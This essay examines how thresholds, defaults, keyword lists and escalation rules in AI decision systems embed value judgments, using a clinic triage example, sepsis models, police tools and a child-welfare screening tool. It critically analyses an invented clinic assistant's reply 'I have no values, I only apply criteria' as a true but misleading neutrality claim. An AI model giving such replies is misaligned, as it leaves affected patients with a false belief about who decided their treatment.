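# Disclosing the value judgments in an AI system's thresholds and defaults

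## What thresholds, defaults, keyword lists and escalation rules decide

Organisations use AI systems to sort more cases than people could read one by one: messages in a clinic's inbox, card payments, posts on a platform, suspects whom the police may release. In most of these systems, a statistical model estimates something about each case, and a set of rules then determines how the case is treated. A *threshold*, or *cutoff*, is the score at which that treatment changes. A *default* is what the system does when nobody chooses otherwise, or when information is missing. A *keyword list* contains words or phrases that trigger blocking, flagging or removal. An *escalation rule* passes a case to a human reviewer, a parent, an emergency service or the police. People write all of these rules, and the rules largely determine which mistakes the system makes and who bears them.

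In an invented example, a clinic uses an assistant, a program that reads patients' messages. It handles 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them emergencies. The assistant gives each message a *score* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the message is an emergency. It flags messages that score at or above a threshold, so that a nurse reads them at once, and leaves the rest in the ordinary queue. It also has a keyword list, with phrases such as "chest pain", and a default that treats unreadable messages as routine. At night, an escalation rule sends flagged messages to an on-call nurse.

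### How a score becomes an action

Predicting an outcome is separate from deciding what to do about it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, illustrates this with the example of forecasting rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. Two people can accept the same forecast and still differ about the umbrella if one of them minds getting wet more.

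Unless a programmer changes it, the library flags a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. The manual itself warns that this is "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Physicians looking for tumours, for instance, will accept a good many unnecessary tests to avoid missing a cancer, so a threshold far below 0.5 may suit them better. In another of the manual's examples, tuned to an insurance company's interests, the best threshold came out at around 0.02. The model and its probabilities stayed exactly as they were; only the resulting labels changed. (So a developer who never gives the matter a thought has still set a threshold. It is 0.5.)

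A threshold can lead to two kinds of mistake: flagging a case that should not have been flagged (a *false positive*, or false alarm) and missing one that should have been (a *false negative*, or miss). *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter, which can delete a genuine email or let an unwanted one through, and the first mistake may well do more harm. For a given model, moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, so reducing both at once requires a better model.

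The clinic's monthly figures make the trade concrete (leaving the keyword list aside):

| Score | Messages | Emergencies | Not emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and above | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| From 0.10 to 0.40 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Below 0.10 | 9,750 | 10 | 9,740 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the assistant catches 60 emergencies, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms. With a threshold of 0.10, and the same messages and scores, it catches 90, misses 10 and raises 160 false alarms. At the lower threshold, 30 more people with an emergency get a nurse's attention at once, and the nurses open 120 more messages that could have waited. Which threshold is better depends on how bad you think each kind of mistake is.

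In real systems, moving a threshold can change the results much more than this. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physicians found 165 hazards. The researchers then ran the same triage software on the messages at two settings. One setting caught 4 of the hazards and raised 6 false alarms. The other caught 154 but raised 1,674 false alarms, flagging about nine in ten of the harmless messages. The software was not very good at telling hazards from harmless messages at either setting. Basu and colleagues attribute the gap in results to the threshold, because the software was no better at making that distinction at one setting than at the other.

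The same test included three general-purpose language models, since superseded, which returned only a yes or no without a score, so nobody could read or adjust a threshold. The researchers instructed them to put patient safety first and err toward escalation. Under that instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 hazards with 237 false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3 with 10. A sentence in a prompt can therefore serve as a threshold, but its wording gives little idea of how cautious the system will be, so someone has to run the system on real cases and count the hazards caught and the false alarms.

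### Base rates and calibrated scores

What a threshold means in practice also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. In the clinic it is only 1%, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. At a threshold of 0.10 the assistant wrongly flags only about 1.6% of the non-emergencies, but there are 9,900 of those, so the false alarms outnumber the emergencies it catches. A low base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor guide, because an assistant that flagged nothing would classify about 99% of messages correctly and miss every emergency.

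Base rates this low are common. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) studied 102,471 messages sent in one month by patients of Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. About 0.55% of the messages came from people in crisis, which covered thoughts of suicide or homicide, self-injury and domestic violence.

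A *calibrated score* matches how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of cases scored 0.2 have it. The clinic's figures are consistent with this, since 30 of the 150 messages scored from 0.10 to 0.40 are emergencies, or 20%. Many scores in use aren't calibrated, and some were never meant to be. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, built it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The current version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the number is not a probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Of the hospital stays they counted as flagged at a threshold of 25, about 14.5% involved sepsis, or roughly six false alerts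 for every true one.

The same score can also mean different things at different health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The base rate of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. A patient who learned that the local threshold was 25 would know very little without also knowing what share of sepsis cases it catches there and how common sepsis is.

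### Rules that need no score

Keyword lists look cruder than scores, and systems often apply them first. Cerebral's system began with a list of 275 words and phrases, among them "feel terrible" and "hopelessness". Only messages that matched the list went to the model for scoring. The system classed the other 92,676 messages, about nine in ten, as non-crises without scoring them. When Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed 17 crisis messages that the system had missed, they found that the list had screened out four of them because the patients had used phrases nobody had thought to include, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist".

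By the researchers' count, the list missed only four crisis messages and let through more than 99% of them. That count depends on staff having noticed the missed messages during their ordinary work. The high rate also depends on the list being so broad. The keyword and pattern rules that Basu and colleagues tried on the Medicaid messages flagged only 42 of the 2,000 and caught 10 of the 165 hazards.

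Defaults are easier to overlook because they apply when something is missing. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART to forecast whether an arrested person would reoffend within two years. One of its inputs is the number of years since the person's last serious offence. Many people have never committed one, so no number is correct, and Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the tool uses a code of 100 years for them. This is sensible because it puts them far from people who have committed one, whereas a zero would have made them look like the most recent offenders.

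Missing information can also prevent a warning. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues discarded those scores. Depending on the health system, between about 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before they had a usable score. Which patients these are depends partly on how fast a hospital can draw and test blood. Similarly, if a patient's message about an emergency reaches the invented clinic garbled, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, because someone decided that unreadable messages should count as routine.

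Escalation rules decide what happens after the system flags something. At Cerebral, a program collected new messages every ten minutes and posted those above the threshold to a channel where crisis specialists read them. The typical wait for a specialist to deal with such a message fell to between 8 and 13 minutes, from an earlier average of more than nine hours. Much of that gain must come from the rule about who gets the message and how soon, because a flag helps only if someone reads it. Staffing therefore bears on the threshold too. A review article, *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026), advises hospitals to consider how many beds and staff they have when choosing alert thresholds. In the clinic, 160 false alarms a month may be tolerable for a team of nurses by day but much less so for the one nurse on call at night.

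A rule about alerts can even make a model ineffective. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a while to reduce noise. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the model's ability to tell patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell almost to chance. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

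### Who sets the rules, and who sees them

Several parties influence these choices. The *developer* builds the system. In the European Union's AI Act, the term for this party is "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The vendor, often the same company, sells the system. The *deployer* uses it on people, and front-line operators such as nurses or police officers work with its output.

Who makes these choices varies a good deal. Epic recommends a sepsis threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and each health system then sets its own. Some keep Epic's number, as did the hospital studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which ran an earlier version at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. In Durham, senior police officers helped decide, before anyone built the model, how heavily to weigh wrongly rating someone high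 risk against wrongly rating someone low risk. At Cerebral, the researchers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, but did not survey patients.

The people affected by these settings seldom see them. A patient at the clinic sees only how quickly a reply comes. A slow reply doesn't reveal that the message scored 0.35 against a threshold of 0.40, or that it was scored at all. When the system fails to flag a case, the person affected is especially unlikely to notice, because from their side nothing happened. The settings are kept in a vendor's software or a deployer's internal documents, where outsiders ordinarily can't look them up.

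Deployers sometimes deliberately withhold a threshold. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests on the search software describes results at "the operational setting used by police" but does not give the setting. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce bias, then reversed the change a month later. When Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say what threshold was in use. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, a deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular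 contact with the Home Office and the police.

### An early statement of the problem

Researchers recognised that design choices carry values before the present generation of AI. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined how a range of working systems came to favour some people unfairly over others. Some airline reservation systems, for example, listed flights in an order that favoured certain carriers. Travel agents could scroll past the first screen but mostly booked from it, so the order shifted business from one airline to another. Friedman and Nissenbaum traced bias to attitudes and practices that existed before the system, to technical constraints and decisions, and to a later mismatch between the system and its users. Some of this bias can arise without anyone intending it. They argued that designers should judge a system by its freedom from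 bias as well as by its reliability and efficiency.

Unlike most of their examples, which only appeared on a screen, the clinic's assistant can answer questions. When patients ask how it ranks their messages, it replies, "I have no values, I only apply criteria." It does compare each score with a threshold, check for "chest pain", and treat anything it cannot read as routine, exactly as the people who set it up arranged. Does the reply mislead patients?

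## Judging whether a claim to have no values misleads

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. Acting on a score requires a threshold.
2. Evidence alone cannot fix the threshold, because every threshold weighs one kind of error against the other.
3. That weighing is a *value judgment*, a judgment about what matters and how much, which facts alone do not settle.
4. A *neutrality claim*, such as "I have no values", leads people to believe that nobody made any such judgment.
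5. What people believe about this affects what they accept and what they contest.

Philosophers of science have debated the first three steps since the 1950s, mostly with laboratories in mind. The other two concern language and psychology, and there is much less evidence about them. A person can accept that every threshold contains a value judgment and still think "I have no values" is an honest reply from a program.

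### Why evidence alone does not set a threshold

Rudner (1953) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence.

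Rudner thought some easier arguments for the same conclusion were weak, such as that somebody chose to do the research, or that scientists have preferences. His opponents could reply that such choices come before the science starts, or that a good scientist keeps preferences out of it. The easy arguments are just as weak against an AI system. Somebody decided to build the clinic's assistant, and its engineers no doubt have opinions, but the same is true of everything people make. An argument from the threshold is stronger because the threshold operates inside the running system and changes which patients wait.

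The most influential objection came three years later, when Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it very probable that the batch contains no active virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will give either the physician or the vet the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for all the less risky ones. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the physician and the vet each decide.

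Jeffrey's proposal is an earlier version of a vendor's claim that "we only supply the score". It defends vendors less well than they might hope, because Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that the physician's decision depends on what is at stake. Under his proposal, the physician still has to make the value judgment that the scientist would otherwise have made.

Isaac Levi, another philosopher of science, disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. As Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi held that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it and can be done with no practical aim. The minimum probability for acceptance can then come from general standards of good inference, without regard to consequences. In Audi's version of Rudner's drug example, a scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic and still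 refuse to support its general use, because evidence good enough to justify believing something may not be good enough to justify risking people's health on it.

Levi and Audi may well be right about belief, but flagging a message is an action. When the clinic's assistant flags a message, one patient gets a nurse at once and another stays in the queue. Audi explicitly separates whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether to act on it, and says that the second question may have moral implications. Rudner's critics therefore dispute his account of science but leave his point about action more or less intact, and that point applies to thresholds because a threshold is a rule for action.

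Accuracy is the obvious standard in Levi's spirit for picking the clinic's threshold, because it seems purely *epistemic* (concerned with truth and not with consequences), but it still weighs one kind of mistake against another. It favours the threshold with the fewest total mistakes. The assistant makes 80 mistakes a month at 0.40 and 170 at 0.10, so accuracy favours 0.40. Adding the mistakes up like this treats a missed emergency as exactly as bad as a nurse opening a routine message early. Hardly any patient or nurse would defend that weighting if asked.

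The first two steps need small repairs. Jeffrey uses an example to show why acting on a probability usually requires a threshold. If you think the ice on a lake will probably hold, you can bet a little money on it or a lot, but if you skate on it, you can't arrange to fall in only part way. Some responses can be adjusted by degrees, like the bet. The clinic could drop its threshold, sort messages by score and have nurses read from the top. The nurses would still stop at some message each day, and the number of nurses on duty would determine which one. The first step should therefore be that acting on a score requires some rule connecting scores to treatment, most commonly a threshold.

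Evidence can also rule out some thresholds without settling the choice among the rest. If no emergency at the clinic ever scored below 0.02, flagging messages below that score would use up nurses' time and catch no emergencies.

People who take a threshold from convention adopt its weighing of errors, whether or not they look at it, though they sometimes say they made no judgment. Rudner gave the example of statisticians, who accept or reject hypotheses at conventional levels of significance, such as 5% or 1%. According to a textbook he quoted, these levels had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification". He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

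The weighing can involve more than comparing two harms. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, considers tools that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. In the simplest model, a formula sets the threshold from the values the decision-maker puts on correct and incorrect decisions. The threshold rises if false positives are considered worse and falls if false negatives are. But needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and it also harms families and neighbourhoods. Long leaves open how to balance these concerns against the risk to other people, but he holds that whoever sets the threshold has taken a position on that balance.

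### Whether the score itself is free of values

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's objection. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has probability *p*, a scientist must accept the further hypothesis that its probability is *p*, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he acknowledged difficulties with his own view, and counted Rudner's point among the most serious. Another difficulty was that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

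In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas sides with Rudner. She thinks estimating the chance of error only moves the value judgment back a step, because someone must still decide whether the estimate is reliable enough.

A person can hold a degree of belief without also deciding to accept that they hold it, so that regress is not obviously a problem. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel imagines an ideal Bayesian scientist, who revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and argues that inductive risk does not force such a scientist to make value judgments about consequences.

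Douglas's practical examples are harder to answer. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist who is quick to see cancer in doubtful slides makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while one who is slow to see it may leave people exposed. So the weighing of errors can begin with the raw data, well before anyone calculates a probability.

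The same thing can happen with an AI system, because many models learn from cases that people have labelled. The physicians who reviewed the Medicaid messages had to decide which ones counted as hazards. A model trained on labels like theirs would give higher scores if the physicians counted every doubtful message as a hazard, and more patients would cross any given threshold. A careful developer can limit the problem by reporting results twice, once with all the doubtful cases counted as hazards and once with none, which gives users a range that a single score based on one set of labels does not.

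Several philosophers have applied the argument to machine learning. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, concludes that tools for predicting reoffending are value-laden in ways similar to human decision-making, because designing them requires people to make tradeoffs. Johnson goes further in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* She thinks that even a superhuman engineer with no commercial or selfish motives could not build an algorithm free of values. One of her examples is a program that tells human shapes from other shapes. We would tolerate more mistakes from it if it switched on an office light than if it kept a self-driving car from hitting people.

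Johnson also considers a fallback position much like Jeffrey's, that only the updating of probabilities from a fixed body of evidence needs to be free of values. She argues that even if such updating can be free of values, a program confined to it would have very limited use. The clinic example supports her argument, because a list of 10,000 probabilities doesn't help patients until someone decides which messages to read first.

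Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) argues that some of this reasoning is too hasty. Engineers often have good epistemic reasons for preferring one learning method to another, and a blanket claim that values are everywhere obscures those reasons. Yet Sterkenburg agrees that putting a method into practice inevitably involves other value judgments. The disagreement is about how much values influence the design of the learning method, which does not include the clinic's threshold.

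### When "we only supply the score" is a good defence

A vendor can fairly use Jeffrey's defence if its customers are in the same position as his physician and vet, meaning they receive a number they can interpret and make the decision themselves.

COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of rearrest, shows the defence at its best. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. To count wrong flags, ProPublica had to decide what a flag was. As Long points out, the journalists themselves divided the scores into "low risk" (1 to 4) and "high risk" (5 to 10), a division that COMPAS does not employ. A vendor can reasonably say that it did not choose a threshold that somebody else drew through its scores. (It remains answerable for the scores, and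 for what it advises courts to do with them.)

Epic's sepsis score fits the defence less well. Hospitals make the decision, as Jeffrey would want, but because the score is not a probability, they cannot weigh false alerts against missed cases until they have tested it on their own patients. A hospital that simply keeps Epic's recommended threshold relies on Epic's judgment about how many false alerts each detected case of sepsis is worth, and the two share responsibility for that judgment.

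A claim to have made no value judgments can mislead when a system sorts scores into bands or colours, even if nobody mentions a threshold. Suppose the clinic's vendor removes the flags and shows every message with its score, in red from 0.40 upwards, amber from 0.10 to 0.40 and green below that. The vendor can now say that nurses decide for themselves, but nurses will not open the green messages first. Ten of the 9,750 green messages each month come from people with an emergency, and whoever drew the line between green and amber has largely decided how long those ten people wait.

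In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for experts who advise governments, partly by looking at how they must report their results. An adviser who has to answer "likely" or "unlikely" must put an in-between finding in one category or the other, and one of the two mistakes may be much worse. Rounding 0.38 to 0.4 also loses detail, but it does no harm unless someone's treatment changes at 0.4.

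The defence fails most clearly when the threshold is preset. If the assistant arrives set to 0.40, the vendor has chosen how messages are sorted at every clinic that never opens the settings page. Whatever the vendor might say about the score, the assistant that says "I only apply criteria" both scores the messages and applies the threshold that sorts them.

### How a true sentence can mislead

A more direct defence of the assistant's reply is that it is true. A program that compares numbers arguably has no values. Sterkenburg accepts that values enter machine learning, but places them in the choices of human engineers and questions what it would mean for an algorithm to make choices. On this view, the values belong to the people who set the assistant up, and a patient who wants to discuss values should talk to them.

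That shows, at most, that the reply is not a lie. Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe to be false, whereas you can mislead someone into a false belief by saying something true. The philosopher Jennifer Saul doubts that misleading people is generally morally better than lying to them. If a program has no beliefs, it may be unable to lie, but the people who write or approve its replies can still mislead patients through it, deliberately or by accident.

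The philosopher of language Paul Grice explained how true statements can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant and to give enough information, so they infer whatever would make the remark fit that assumption. Grice called what the speaker conveys this way an *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher recommending a student for a philosophy job writes only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. Readers infer that the student is no good at philosophy, although the teacher never wrote that.

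The clinic's patients asked how the assistant ranks their messages. "I have no values" answers that question only if the lack of values affects the ranking, so patients will naturally infer that nobody's priorities affected their place in the queue. The word "only" in "I only apply criteria" strengthens that impression. Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, and the assistant could do so here by saying, "I have no values, but the people who set my threshold accepted that I would miss 40 emergencies a month." That sentence is startling but consistent. The original reply misled patients by leaving out the second clause.

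Whether patients draw this conclusion is an empirical question. Johnson cites a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US pollster, which found that 40% of people thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. If patients think similarly, a claim of neutrality would confirm what a large minority already believe and meet some resistance from the rest.

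The survey is only indirect evidence, however, because Pew asked about programs in general and did not test the effect of a neutrality claim. Bias also differs from a value judgment. Someone may think the assistant treats all patients alike and still realise that a person chose its threshold. A proper test would randomly give some patients the reply with "I have no values" and others the same reply without it, then ask both groups whether anyone had decided how many emergencies to miss. Without such results, the fourth step is plausible and probably true of some patients, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

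The last step also rests more on argument than on measurement. A patient who thinks that facts alone determined the queue can complain only that the assistant got the facts wrong, while one who knows that people chose the threshold can ask them to lower it, or decide to telephone next time. In Douglas's dioxin case, an industry-sponsored review of the rat slides in the 1990s made dioxin look less dangerous and was used to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. A resident who took the tumour counts for plain data would have had no reason to ask how the reviewers had treated the doubtful slides.

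Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, make a similar claim about the research field as a whole. They argue that when researchers see the rise of one type of model as objective progress, they don't notice the values behind it and so accept them by default. This supports the fifth step only by analogy, since their subject is how a discipline develops. The belief also changes nothing for some people, such as a patient who would not have complained or telephoned anyway.

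### A test for neutrality claims

Since the same words can mislead one person and not another, a test has to start from a particular reader. Four questions will do:

1. What does this person want to know or decide?
2. Did anyone make a value judgment that bears on it?
3. Would the sentence leave this person believing that nobody did, or mistaken about who did or what they decided?
4. Would the truth change what this person accepts, asks for or does?

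If the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all yes, the sentence misleads that person, even if it is literally true.

**"I have no values."** As an answer to a patient who asks how the assistant ranks messages, this probably misleads. People chose the threshold, the patient is likely to come away thinking otherwise, and the truth might lead the patient to telephone. It doesn't mislead a nurse who sat on the committee that chose the threshold. Nor need it mislead a patient who has mentioned heavy drinking and asks whether the assistant disapproves. That patient wants to know whether the program is judging them, and the reply may be a kind one. (What chatbots should say about their own opinions is a wider subject, on which companies have rules.)

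A neutrality claim is also harmless when little depends on the judgment behind it, as with the office light, or when the reader learns of the judgment alongside the claim. It is harmful when the reader has something to lose and no other way of finding out about the judgment.

"I apply the clinic's criteria" is better because it tells patients whose rules they are and whom to ask about them. Patients may still take "criteria" to mean a medical definition of an emergency, when the threshold also reflects how many false alarms the clinic was willing to have its nurses read. Whether the sentence misleads depends largely on whether the clinic chose the criteria. If the clinic kept the vendor's preset threshold without reviewing it, patients will think its doctors made a decision that they never made.

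A vendor who says "the score is objective" might mean that the same message always gets the same score, or that the scores match reality. A buyer can check both claims. A clinic manager who understands this and knows that the threshold is a separate choice won't be misled, but one who thinks the score will work equally well at any clinic may be badly wrong. Patients are the most likely to be misled, because they never see the score and will take "objective" to describe how the clinic treats them. The vendor could instead say that about 20% of this clinic's messages with scores between 0.10 and 0.40 turn out to be emergencies, which is more informative and doesn't imply where the threshold should be.

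**"We set this threshold to miss few emergencies."** The speaker admits to making a choice, takes responsibility for it and says which error it is meant to reduce. Rudner proposed that objectivity lies partly in being precise about which value judgments one makes. By that standard, this sentence is more objective than the one that uses the word "objective".

Such a claim can still mislead. At a threshold of 0.10, the assistant misses 10 emergencies in 100, which some people would call few, but at 0.40 it misses 40, which nobody should call few. The stated reason may also not be the real one. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between the reasons that justify a choice and the reasons that motivated it. In the example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes for better care for the elderly. The public case for the vote may be sound, but the politician votes that way for the money.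 If the clinic in fact chose 0.40 because it had only one nurse on at night, a patient deciding whether to send a message at 2 a.m. needs to know that.

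## Finding the value judgments in a system

The clinic at least knows that it has a threshold. Other choices of the same kind are harder to find, because the people who made them took them for engineering or didn't notice making them. One way to find them is to follow a single case through the system and write down what somebody settled at each of six stages:

1. What does the system predict?
2. Which data count?
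3. How does it group scores before anyone sees them?
4. Where does the threshold sit?
5. What happens by default?
6. Who may override the result?

It helps to compare each answer with a reasonable alternative. If the alternative would flag different people but leave measured accuracy nearly the same, then somebody's priorities, convenience, or habit settled the choice rather than accuracy, and a disclosure should account for it.

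Anyone can invent an implausible alternative to a setting, so the comparison should be limited to reasonable ones. Good candidates are settings that an earlier version used, that another organisation uses now, or that a member of staff argued for unsuccessfully. Running each one on the same past cases as the current setting shows how many people would be treated differently.

The test is useful because a prediction problem seldom has a single best model. Often, many models predict about equally well even though they use different data or combine the data differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. These models can still disagree about particular people, and when they do, accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer one person's result to another's.

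### A tool for deciding whom to investigate

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone reports child abuse to Allegheny County. For most other reports that a child may be in danger, mainly reports of neglect, county screeners decide whether to send an investigator to the home. Since August 2016, they have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years if the county investigates.

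The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and published the results in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). The county gave the auditors records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of data from the tool's use in early 2021. The auditors mostly studied the version in use in July 2021. They retrained it without some of the data, recalculated scores under different rules, and read the developers' reports to see how each choice was made. Their reconstruction may contain small errors, because their records differed slightly from those used to build that version and the county had not replied to their two requests for comment by the time they published.

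### What the tool predicts, and from which data

The developers explained their choice of target in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Entry into foster care is a recorded event and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Screeners also don't decide who enters foster care, which makes it harder for a high score to bring about the outcome it predicts. The first version had a second score, which predicted whether someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. County leaders never liked that score. People report families for many reasons, and when the county reviewed some cases, the score proved a poor guide to which ones deserved an investigation. The county chose between the two targets by considering what each one meant.

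The ACLU objects that the model predicts the authorities' own decisions to remove children, which the tool can then influence. The separation between screeners and investigators weakens this feedback loop but can't eliminate it, because removals often begin with an investigation. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* doesn't mention this issue and describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". However, the model's target excludes harm that nobody discovers and includes mistaken removals.

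Choosing the data involved a threshold that no family would ever hear about. For the first version, the developers cut the 800 variables to 71 by looking at each one's t-statistic, a measure of how clearly its contribution stands out from chance. Somebody had to decide how large a t-statistic was large enough. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers called that threshold "rather arbitrary" and attributed it to "trial and error". As the ACLU points out, it could have settled whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis, or a history of eligibility for public benefits, made an investigation more likely. (The footnote is to the developers' credit. Plenty of systems must contain a number like that with no footnote.)

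To test choices like these, the auditors used the developers' main measure of accuracy, the *AUC*, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The auditors' baseline model had an AUC of 0.739, which fell to 0.737 when they retrained it without records from the juvenile probation system. In a thousand pairs of children, each with one child who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the retrained model would rank about two more pairs in the wrong order. The tool counted a household member's time on probation however long ago it was, and this marked 27% of reports involving Black households and 9% of the others. Removing the records would have mattered much more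 to the marked households, cutting the share of them labelled high risk by more than 10%.

Removing all the variables that record whether someone had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits had a similar result. A family can do nothing to change these records. The AUC was again 0.737. Among reports that named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Leaving out the "ever" variables narrowed the gap to 15.6 points. That matters for some families, but most of the gap remained, so these variables were not its main source.

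Records of mental-health and addiction treatment came only from public agencies, so a parent who paid for a private therapist looked the same in the model's data as one who had never needed help. The auditors found that among people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, those with the record scored up to three points higher on the tool's 20-point scale. A rise of that size, from 15 to 18, is enough to change what happens to a family.

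The developers' own method suggests a standard for when accuracy is "nearly the same". For the second version they used LASSO, which penalises a model for relying on many variables, and chose the heaviest penalty that kept the AUC within one standard error, a measure of chance variation, of the best result. They were therefore already willing to give up a little accuracy for a simpler model. With around 14,000 test records, a loss of 0.002 is probably well within one standard error, so by the same standard they could have left out probation records.

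They also passed up a larger gain. In the tests that Chouldechova and colleagues reported in 2018, a copy of the original model had an AUC of 0.74, and a more complex model, XGBoost, had 0.80. The county nevertheless adopted a LASSO model that November, with a formula that people can write down and inspect. The developers had said that decision-makers may be reluctant to use models they cannot interpret. That is a respectable reason to accept less accuracy, but it makes it hard to argue that the county needed the probation records to gain 0.002.

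(Measured accuracy also depends on who does the measuring, and how. The developers found that they had overstated the first version's accuracy, partly because they had split siblings from the same report between the data that trained the model and the data that tested it.)

A choice that fails the test can still be a value judgment. The county considered including race among the variables and decided against it. Suppose that adding race would have raised the AUC noticeably. The test would then not pick out the omission, because the alternative would not be equally accurate, yet leaving race out is about as clear a value judgment as one could find. The test is good at exposing choices that look technical. It can't certify that the rest are free of values. (HRDAG's own short account of the audit, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, lists race as an input, which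 is a mistake, and a reason to check an inventory against the model itself.)

### From a probability to an investigation

The remaining four stages do not change the model. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks children, so changing the threshold or who may overrule it does not affect the AUC. The effects of choices at these stages can be measured by counting the people whose treatment changes and the mistakes that result.

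The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the children's records in the old test data. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that this choice of scale "was not a principled decision". As a result of it, two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 enter foster care, although the score sounds like near certainty.

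The screener then sees at most one number for the whole household, the highest score of any child in it. The ACLU gives the example of a report about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The children score 5, 10 and 18, in order of age. The county's rule gives the family a score of 18, though the county could instead show the screener all three scores or only the five-year-old's.

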